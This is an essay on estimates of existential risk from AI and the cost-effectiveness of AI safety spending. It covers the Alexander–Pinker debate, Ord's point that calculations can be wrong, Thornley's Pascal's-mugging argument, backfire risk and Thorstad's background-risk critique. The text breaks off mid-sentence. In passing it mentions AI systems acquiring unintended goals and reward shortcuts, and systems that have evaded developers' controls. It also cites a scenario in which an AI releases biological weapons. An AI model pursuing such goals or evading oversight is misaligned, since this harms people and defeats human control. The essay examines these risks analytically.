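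In his open letter, he first argues that a real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He thinks people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit until a machine knows everything.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says he needs only the ordinary sense of intelligence in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation improves on the last, some later generation will surpass humans, and he knows of no good reason to expect progress to stop just before then. He also cites research that found a general factor of cognitive ability in rats and primates, which means that animals good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Similarly, the AI models that translate best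 also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

He then goes through Pinker's record. In 2022, some language models could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. By the time of the October letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

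Alexander is clearly right about the trend, so anyone whose low p(doom) depends on AI staying less capable than people needs a new argument. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. Designing a new weapon or building a factory, unlike proving a theorem, usually involves trial and error in the physical world. This need for experiments could slow a hostile AI system and give people time to notice, although it would help less if people were already letting AI systems run laboratories and factories.

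Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the exchange, reports that Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over that control voluntarily. Alexander also thinks a machine can acquire goals that its builders never intended, because training may lead it to generalise wrongly or find shortcuts to a reward. This weakens the paperclip objection, since a machine might understand perfectly well what its builders wanted and still be motivated to pursue something else.

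Pinker is also sceptical of numerical estimates of the risk. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) cites earlier posts in which Alexander put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a related complaint he made that year, in which he accused people worried about AI of adding "one dubious assumption after another" to a chain of abstract reasoning.

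That complaint is a reasonable objection to a single detailed story, such as "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander helped write in which an AI system releases biological weapons in mid-2030. It is a weaker objection to an estimate that covers many possible routes to catastrophe, because most of the details could be wrong and a catastrophe could still happen.

Neither side's arguments establish a particular probability. Alexander gives good reasons to think that AI could surpass people and have the wrong goals, but someone could accept all of them and put the risk at 5% instead of 25%. Pinker gives reasons for a lower figure, but they are mostly claims about what is likely, and several would have to hold very reliably for the risk to be as low as one in a million.

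### Are the numbers too unreliable to guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI existential risk. They considered three ways of justifying a probability. Insurers use past frequencies, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no other kind of event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can use well-tested physical theory to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of how societies will respond to advanced AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they do not regard as a sound basis for restricting what people may do.

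They argued that a good record on other questions does not solve the problem, because forecasters' records contain too few rare events to show who is good at predicting them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. The chance that none of the disasters happens is about 37% on the first forecaster's estimates and almost 100% on the second's. If none happens, the evidence therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of less than three, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

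People's answers also depend heavily on the form of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of AI-caused extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of other low-probability events, the median fell to less than one in a million. Experts show similar inconsistency. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job.

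Some people who work on AI are just as doubtful about the figures. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recently gave a range of 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who makes such estimates "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes if AI systems begin designing better versions of themselves. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer.

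These are equally strong reasons not to treat either 10% or 0.01% as a measurement. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can know that it is tiny. A government still has to choose a policy without an estimate, and if it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk is too small, or too hard to reduce, to justify action.

A decision-maker can sometimes avoid giving an exact estimate by finding the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If a charity could use the same money to save a life for every $5,000, it would save 200,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, the programme saves as many in expectation when the probability of extinction is 1 in 4,000:

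1/4,000 × 1/10 × 8 billion = 200,000

Someone unsure whether the probability is 1% or 10% can still decide between the two options, because both figures are well above the threshold of 1 in 4,000. But if the programme would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and the decision depends on which figure is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have to act under uncertainty. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of the risk, such as measures that help society withstand attacks whether or not AI was involved. They mainly object to expensive or restrictive policies that are justified only if the probability of catastrophe is high. A supporter of AI safety spending could accept much of this and still fund cheap precautions, but a supporter of halting AI development would have to answer the objection.

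### Why very low estimates are fragile

In their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*, the philosopher Toby Ord and his colleagues Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out a further problem with extremely low estimates. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is right, but the theory behind it might be false, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made an arithmetical mistake.

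Let *X* be the disaster and let *A* mean "the argument is sound". The full probability of the disaster is

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and it is the only term an expert's calculation supplies. The other terms cover the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Suppose experts calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, and arguments of this kind contain a serious flaw 1 time in 1,000. We also need to know how likely the disaster is if the argument fails. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this probability might be low as well. If it is 1 in 1,000, then

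P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the answer. But if the chance of disaster is only one in a million even when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about two in a billion, which is close to the original estimate.

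Serious errors occur in high-stakes calculations. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little to the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Ord and his colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They were concerned that a safety argument cannot support a probability of disaster far below the chance that the argument itself is wrong. They were not arguing that the collider was dangerous.

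Several independent arguments can support a much lower probability than a single argument can. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example above, the total risk would then fall to about 2 in a billion. Physicists had something like this for the collider. They had theoretical reasons to think that any tiny black holes would evaporate, and they knew that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

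No equivalent record exists for AI systems more capable than people, and the arguments for a low risk often depend on shared assumptions about how such systems will behave. Suppose LeCun's reasoning would justify a risk of 0.01% if it were sound, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is mistaken. If the risk in that case is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, the total risk is about 0.06%, six times his figure. If the chance that he is mistaken is 1 in 10, the total is about 0.5%.

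The formula undermines extreme pessimism just as much. Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that his argument is flawed, and humanity would have a 50% chance of survival if it is, the overall chance of survival rises to about 1 in 200, which is still very low but about fifty times higher than his estimate.

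Allowing for mistakes does not make every imaginable threat worth taking seriously. The stranger's threat in Pascal's mugging remains absurd even if one argument against it is faulty, because there was never any evidence for it. If an argument against a threat fails, the probability of the threat depends on everything else we know. For AI, that includes rapid progress, systems that have already evaded their developers' controls, and many specialists' estimates that the risk is 10% or more. Suppose someone would put the risk at only one in a million if their argument for safety failed. To bring the overall risk down to 10^−20, that argument would need to have less than a 1 in 100 trillion chance of being wrong.

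## Why does the chance of making a difference matter more than the size of the risk?

A high risk of AI catastrophe doesn't refute the charge that AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). Supporters of AI safety often respond to that charge by pointing out that many specialists put the risk at 10% or more.

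Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time. Everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by puts the chance that this will work at one in a "bajillion", Thornley's word for an absurdly large number. The stranger replies that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When the passer-by objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger says it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

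Nobody should hand over a wallet on hearing this. The coin has a 50% chance of landing tails whether or not the passer-by pays, and there is no reason to believe that the stranger can control it. The baseline risk is enormous, but handing over the wallet reduces it by almost nothing. The same reasoning applies if God and the coin are replaced by an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and the stranger promises to deflect it.

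Thornley thinks one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high, or at least high enough that AI safety isn't a mugging. His reasons are that the outcome is still undecided and that his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

This is a good reason to put the chance far above one in a bajillion, but the chance could still be tiny. Suppose someone has to persuade a friend to persuade an adviser to persuade a minister, whose decision might then prevent a catastrophe. If each of these four steps has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, the combined chance is 1 in 100 million, which is worth 80 expected lives among the eight billion people alive today. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the total is 1 in a trillion, worth less than a hundredth of a life. Both sets of numbers are invented, and we can't tell which is closer to the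 truth from the number of introductions separating two people.

### Individuals, societies and voters

One reader of Thornley's post replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what a government or a whole society should do. Thornley accepted that if the risk is high, the world or the US government probably has a high chance of averting it. He still thinks that anyone who assumes the same of a single person should say so, because that assumption is doubtful.

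Another reader pointed out that small contributions can add up. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point. If they all followed a rule of ignoring chances that small, that reduction would be lost.

This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only that each contribution is small, but it depends on the contributions adding up. If 10,000 people each give a wallet to the stranger in the alley, what he promises is no more likely to happen, because he is lying to all of them. Contributions to safety research could add up or not. A researcher might have a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference because thousands of people share the credit for an approach that works. Or the approach itself might have only a one-in-a-million chance of working, in which case hiring another 10,000 people to pursue it would hardly help.

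Voting belongs with the contributions that add up. Suppose that 100 million people vote in an election between two candidates, and forecasters expect the better candidate to get between 45 million and 55 million votes, with each total equally likely. An extra vote then has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate's policies would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, the vote is worth about $30,000 to the country in expectation. But if the forecast is 25 million to 35 million, the vote has practically no chance of deciding the result, even though just as much is at stake and the worse candidate is more likely to win.

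A 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference can be worth acting on. A voter can estimate the chance of deciding an election from opinion polls and the number of voters, but nobody has comparable data for research on AI.

Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", makes a similar comparison with aviation. Engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million, and a pilot who skips refresher training might well get through an emergency anyway. Each training session therefore lowers the chance of a crash only very slightly, yet most people admire pilots who practise diligently and don't think they have been fooled. Here too, though, airlines know from decades of accident investigations which precautions work.

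### From the size of a risk to lives saved per dollar

Measuring good in lives saved shows where the size of the risk enters the 80,000 Hours formula. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) use the same three factors in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, but call the first importance instead of scale. In the invented example used earlier, the baseline risk is 1%, the budget is $2 billion a year, and doubling the budget would remove a hundredth of the risk.

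- Importance: a 1% risk to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, so solving 1% of the problem saves 800,000 lives.
- Tractability: a 100% increase in resources solves 1% of the problem, so a 1% increase solves 0.01% of it.
- Neglectedness: a 1% increase in resources costs $20 million.

So $20 million saves 8,000 lives, or one life for every $2,500. If doubling the budget removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the cost would rise to $250,000 per life.

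In this formula, a tenfold change in the baseline risk has the same effect as a tenfold change in tractability. But the baseline risk can't exceed 100%, so someone who already puts it at 10% can raise the estimated benefit at most tenfold by becoming more pessimistic. Tractability can be arbitrarily low, since doubling the budget might remove a tenth of the risk, a millionth of it, or none.

Considering the chance of making a difference can greatly change how threats rank. Suppose one threat has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and spending $100 million would cut that risk by one-millionth. A second threat has only a 0.01% chance, but the same sum would cut it by a tenth.

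| | First threat | Second threat |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 10% | 0.01% |
| Share of the risk that $100 million removes | One millionth | One tenth |
| Fall in the probability of extinction | 10^−7 | 10^−5 |
| Expected lives saved among people alive today | 800 | 80,000 |
| Cost per life | $125,000 | $1,250 |

Money can do a hundred times more good against one threat than against another that is a thousand times more likely. For this reason, the economist Charles Jones's model of optimal spending includes how effective the spending is as well as how large the risk is.

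The size of the risk may also be related to how much spending can reduce it. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 95% because they think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system and companies will build one anyway. That person should probably expect an extra million dollars to achieve very little. Someone else might put it at 0.1% because they expect companies to solve the problem in the ordinary course of business, in which case extra money is mostly unnecessary. Spending may do the most good if the truth is somewhere in between.

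### Gowers's eight million lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a simple version of the argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the work is surely worth doing, because "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million." Gowers has agreed to join the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman founded the institute after winning a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and announcing that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety.

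The arithmetic is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, since a thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million people. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% risk would fall only to 9.99%, and the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000.

The 0.1% is Gowers's supposition. For it to be right, if the baseline risk is 10%, the mathematicians would have to prevent 1 in 100 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They would have to prevent 1 in 10 if the baseline risk is 1%, and all of them if it is 0.1%.

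Suppose the baseline probability of extinction is 10%. Mathematicians would have to produce a useful theory before anyone builds a dangerous system. The companies that build the most powerful systems would have to use the theory, and it would have to prevent a catastrophe that nobody else's work would have prevented. If these steps have chances of 20%, 25% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeed, the combined chance is 1%, and Gowers's figure is right. If each has a 5% chance, the probability of extinction falls by only about 1 in 80,000, which would save 100,000 lives in expectation.

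These chances are invented, but they suggest that 0.1% is optimistic for one small institute. The institute could still be an excellent use of money even if the true figure is much lower. Suppose it spends $100 million. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save 20,000 lives with that money. To match it, the institute would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 400,000, which is a four-hundredth of the reduction Gowers supposed and a fifth of the one in the more pessimistic calculation.

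But malaria charities may not be the right comparison. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. Tsimerman thinks the problem needs "all hands on deck". That is a good reason for mathematicians to use the skills they have, but a donor who could fund either the institute or a campaign for a treaty would still have to compare their chances of success.

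### Published estimates of what the money buys

Several people have tried to estimate how much AI safety work reduces the risk, but none could measure it directly. A randomised trial would need many copies of the world, as NunoSempere (2026) observes in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. The estimates therefore combine some data on budgets and staff with guesses about results.

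In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, lowering the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They meant these figures to be very cautious, and acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

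Counting only people alive today, they estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would save 80,000 lives. That is $12,500 per life, compared with the $4,000 they assume for distributing bednets against malaria. At that cost, AI safety is the better use of money only if future people count too. But with a baseline risk of 5%, the median in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the cost falls to $250 per life.

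The 1% figure may also be out of date. In 2021, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus spent less than $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion was more than 30 years of its spending. The main charitable funders now expect to give more than $1 billion in a single year. If earlier grants paid for the most promising projects, another $1 billion would reduce the risk less than it would have in 2021. Diminishing returns also affect how to divide a budget among different risks.

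Denkenberger and colleagues used ranges instead of single guesses for uncertain quantities. Their computer model drew a random value from each range, calculated the result, and repeated this up to 32,000 times. In the results for a field that had already spent $3 billion, each further dollar preserved between 8 × 10^−15 (5th percentile) and 5 × 10^−12 (95th percentile) of humanity's long-term potential, a range of about 600-fold.

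In an analysis written several years before its publication, NunoSempere guessed that the whole AI safety community had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, then divided the community's estimated cost by that reduction. The community's total effect is easier to judge than one researcher's tiny contribution, but the 2% is only what seemed a reasonable upper limit.

NunoSempere also reports the default settings of a 2023 model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In these, a very large AI project costs $8 billion to $20 billion and reduces existential risk by 0.6%.

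The table puts the four estimates on a common scale. It treats the reductions as percentage points and counts only the eight billion people alive now.

| Estimate | Cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| *The Case for Strong Longtermism* | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | $20 million to $12.5 billion | $25 to $15,600 |
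| NunoSempere | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,600 |
| Rethink Priorities, default settings | $130 million to $330 million | $170 to $420 |

The highest of the four cost estimates is about 7,000 times the lowest. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, AI safety is a better use of money whenever lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points costs less than $4 billion. Most of the estimates are well below that, which gives some support for spending more. But they come mostly from people who already took the problem seriously, and they share many assumptions, so they are not independent evidence.

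How an analyst averages uncertain results can matter as much as the guesses behind them. In NunoSempere's model, the median cost of a 0.01-point reduction in risk is about $27 million, but the mean cost is about $94 billion. The mean is so high because in a few simulated cases the community achieves almost nothing, which makes each unit of risk reduction extremely expensive. A donor with a fixed sum to spend needs the average reduction per dollar instead, and by that measure a 0.01-point reduction costs about $7 million.

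### Estimates for a single career

Estimates of what one person can achieve vary just as widely. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures the effect of a career in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. One of its models assumes that 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that returns diminish logarithmically, so that *n* people lower it by

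20% × ln(*n*) ÷ ln(100,000)

With 350 people already in the field, one more career averts about 49 microdooms. With 1,100 people, a more recent count, the estimate falls to 16. A simpler model without diminishing returns gives 10. The post calls its models "extremely naive and simple", and they all assume an existential risk from AI above 20%.

This formula also shows that dividing the field's total achievement by the number of people in it overstates what one more person would add. The first 350 people together lower the risk by about 10 percentage points, an average of 290 microdooms each, but the next person lowers it by only 49. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* found this problem in an earlier estimate, which gave every researcher an equal share of the credit. Doubling the number of researchers from 500 to 1,000 would probably not double their chance of averting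 disaster.

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to establish a lower limit on that value. He assumes a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, a 5% cut in that risk each time total safety research doubles, and a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. On these assumptions, a short career before human-level AI arrives does as much good as donating $13.6 million to highly effective global health charities. The same assumptions imply that the career lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about 2 to 4 in 100 million, hundreds of times less than the lowest microdoom figure.

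Hazem later corrected the 0.75% estimate, which had been attributed to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters. Their actual estimate was 25%. Using that number makes the career about 33 times more valuable, so the baseline risk does matter if the share of it that research removes is held fixed. But the figure for that share, a 5% cut per doubling, came from a comment on an online forum, and Hazem says nobody has measured it.

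*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low estimate of 830 years of life saved per researcher and a median estimate of 5 million, about 6,000 times more. The largest factor in that difference, 250, comes from tractability. The low estimate assumes a 1% chance that research cuts the risk by 1%, while the median estimate assumes a 50% chance that it cuts the risk by 5%. Different assumptions about how many years of life are at stake account for a factor of 6, and different numbers of researchers account for a factor of 4.

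Researchers could get better evidence on tractability, at least for the early steps. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants whom a research fellowship narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If the accepted group went on to do much more useful research, the fellowship probably helped. Researchers could make similar comparisons for campaigns to change laws. Someone would still have to judge how much the extra research or the new law reduces the risk of extinction, and estimates differ most on that question.

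### When safety work makes catastrophe more likely

In Thornley's story, the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing. Real attempts to reduce a risk can also increase it, which is known as backfire risk. The relevant figure is therefore

chance of averting a catastrophe − chance of causing one

Suppose a project has a 3 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one. The net benefit is 1 in 100,000, a third of the figure that ignores the harm. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is actually 4 in 100,000, the project does more harm than good. When the two chances are similar in size, a modest error in estimating either one can easily make a harmful project look beneficial, or a beneficial one look harmful.

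People who work on AI disagree about how serious the risk is that safety research will do harm. In a comment on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the whole difficulty is making the effect positive. He thinks that even worthless research does harm, because it takes attention from better work, and that researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. Michael Dickens, another commenter, believes much past safety research was harmful because it made AI products easier to sell and so sped up development.

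NunoSempere raises the related worry that the rationality community, an online movement that was among the first to warn about AI, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators. The model behind NunoSempere's estimates counts the benefits but not such harms.

These examples are a good reason to take backfire seriously, but it's hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Other companies might have built similar systems a few years later, with less concern for safety. Past harm also doesn't show that the next project will be harmful. NunoSempere points out that drawing attention to AI's power may have been dangerous when few people had noticed it, but can do little further damage now.

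Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to do harm. This is a reasonable answer to someone who says only that the effects are unpredictable, because unknown good and bad effects may roughly cancel out. It doesn't answer specific arguments such as Dickens's claim about commercial products, which gives a reason to expect harm from one kind of research. Testing whether a model is dangerous may be safer in this respect than making a model more useful to customers.

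The Rethink Priorities model accounts for backfire, the chance that a project does harm. According to a comment on Hazem's post, the model's default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of making no difference. If the project does make a difference, the effect has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and about a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the good and bad effects are equally large, backfire cancels 43% of the expected benefit. If the bad effects are more than about 2.3 times as large as the good ones, the project does more harm than good on average.

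When Rethink Priorities ran simulations that included the far future, the average value of reducing existential risk was positive in some runs and negative in others, even with 150,000 samples per run. In most samples the work changed nothing, so the average depended on a handful in which it saved or destroyed an enormous future. The average stabilised after billions of samples. The instability is a problem with the simulation, not evidence that safety work is as likely to hurt as to help. But more samples can't correct the 70% and 30% figures, which are the modellers' guesses.

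Because of the same uncertainty, Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain how safety work has done harm in the past and how they would avoid repeating it. He considers this more important than adjusting the numbers in a model.

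## How much future is lost if later risks are counted?

Preventing extinction this century would save the people alive today and allow later generations to exist. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives assumes that humanity then survives for a billion years. But humanity could avoid an AI catastrophe this century and still die out in the next century because of a pandemic, a war or another AI system. The more likely later extinction is, the fewer future lives we should expect to save by preventing a catastrophe now.

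The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection in the most detail. In a 2023 working paper, he argues that people who estimate the value of preventing extinction make three mistakes. They state the risk as a total over the whole future instead of per century, ignore background risk (the risk of extinction, now and later, from every cause except the one a project reduces), and assume a far larger future population than demographers expect. The journal *Ethics* published a version of the paper in October 2024 as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (Thorstad, 2024).

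He criticizes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or decisively, in present choices. For the sake of argument, he accepts that a future with more good lives is better and that people should judge actions by their expected value, and disputes only the numbers used to calculate it.

### What surviving one century is worth

Suppose that each century of human life has value *v*, and that humanity has the same chance *r* of going extinct in every century. If people survive this century, they get *v* for this century, a 1 − *r* chance of another *v* in the next, and so on. The total is

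*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

An action that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount *f* gives humanity an extra chance *f* of receiving that total, so it adds *fv*/*r*. Thorstad derives this result in *High risk, low reward* from a model by Toby Ord. If *r* is 20%, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, and lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 0.05*v*. If *r* is 1%, survival is worth 100 centuries, and the same reduction adds *v*.

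In Bostrom's example, *v* is a billion lives, so his reduction of 10^−8 is worth not 100 million lives but 50 if *r* is 20%, and 1,000 if *r* is 1%.

Bostrom's figure requires the risk to stay extraordinarily low for a very long time. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk per century is *r*, the chance of lasting that long is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. Thorstad calculates that the risk must fall to about 1.6 in a million per century for this chance to reach even 10^−8. (His formula gives about 1.8 in a million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

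Thorstad is right that Bostrom's calculation assumes a safe future. But he goes too far in concluding that Bostrom's small reduction in risk is really a very large one, because the action Bostrom imagined doesn't have to make later centuries safe by itself. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that later generations will make the risk negligible, the action is worth at least a thousandth of Bostrom's figure, or 100,000 lives.

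The correction doesn't make AI safety a poor use of money. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimated that $1 billion of spending would save lives at $12,500 each, counting only people alive today. If each later century also has eight billion people who live for a century, the cost per life falls to $2,500 when *r* is 20% and $125 when *r* is 1%. Both figures are below the $4,000 they assumed for malaria nets, though $2,500 is not far below.

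### When pessimism weakens the case

Some projects may remove a fixed share of the risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points. In that case *r* cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the drop from 20% to 10% is larger but preserves a shorter expected future. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only *v*.

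Thorstad concludes from these results that high existential risk, which people often cite as a reason to reduce that risk, can make reducing it less valuable. If the risk stays high, the future being saved is likely to be short.

This applies only to risk in later centuries. If we give this century its own level of risk, that level does not appear in *fv*/*r*, and *r* is the risk from the next century onwards. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity by 2100, but expects humanity to be safe after that if it survives, should value prevention very highly.

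More optimistic assumptions about progress raise the value of reducing risk less than we might expect. Suppose the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. According to *High risk, low reward*, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth half a century like the present one. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. With a risk of 0.2%, the two figures are 50 and almost 50,000 centuries. Rapid growth therefore makes the value of the cut depend even more on the level of risk.

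### Background risk in an estimate for biosecurity

Thorstad applies his corrections to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed that $250 billion would reduce the risk of extinction from such a catastrophe by a relative 1% in every century, and that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years. Using three estimates of the risk, they found that each year of life saved would cost little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that governments often pay.

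Thorstad first adds background risk, so that humanity can avoid a biological extinction and still go extinct from another cause. He then supposes that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, because people today have little control over what happens in distant centuries. If *b* is the biological risk per century, the spending adds 10^12 × 0.01*b*/*r* years of life, where 10^12 is the total years ten billion people live in a century.

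The table gives the cost of each extra year of life.

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk of 20%, cut in every century | Total risk of 20%, cut in this century only | Total risk of 1%, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
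| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |

(Two figures in Thorstad's own tables, $5 and $13, should be $0.50 and $25 by his formulas.)

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, about $100 per year of life. If the spending helps only this century, biosecurity does better than that in just one case, where the total risk is 1% and biological threats make up at least half of it.

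The result depends heavily on the assumption that the benefit lasts for only one century. If the total risk is 1% and the spending reduces biological risk in every century, the costs are almost the same as in the original estimate. A better vaccine technology might keep working for several centuries, in which case the true cost would lie between these two estimates.

### How many people will there be?

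Estimates of the number of future people usually start from how many the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. MacAskill illustrated one such estimate by drawing a stick figure for every ten billion people. About ten figures represent everyone who has lived so far. If ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years, it would take five million more figures to represent them.

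Thorstad objects that people in rich societies don't have as many children as they can feed. The global fertility rate fell from more than 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 by 2022, and most developed countries have been below the 2 or so needed to keep the population stable for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the global rate settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. With 30 billion future people, Bostrom's reduction of 10^−8 is worth 300 lives.

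Some groups, often religious, still have large families and might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size, and that the groups would need centuries to become a large share of humanity. He is also unconvinced that technology will make people want more children, since washing machines and shorter working hours have not done so.

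These are good reasons to doubt that the population will stay near the maximum, but much weaker reasons to expect it to shrink towards nothing. A permanent decline requires fertility to stay below replacement for centuries. Fertility has more than halved within a single lifetime, so nobody can confidently predict what it will be in 2500.

If the projection is right, it also changes which long-term projects look best. Thorstad points out that raising the number of future people could matter far more than protecting the few who would otherwise exist. Wars and famines would also matter more relative to extinction, since they could permanently reduce the population.

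### Tarsney's model of space settlement

Demographic projections offer little information about a civilisation that spreads beyond Earth. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models that possibility by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that reliably provides 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work to prevent extinction, for which he makes deliberately cautious assumptions. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14.

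If humanity survives the thousand years, people begin settling other stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Life on Earth provides six billion years of healthy life annually, as it does now, and each settled star provides 300 million. To find the expected benefit, Tarsney multiplies 2 × 10^−14 by the total, over all later years *t*, of

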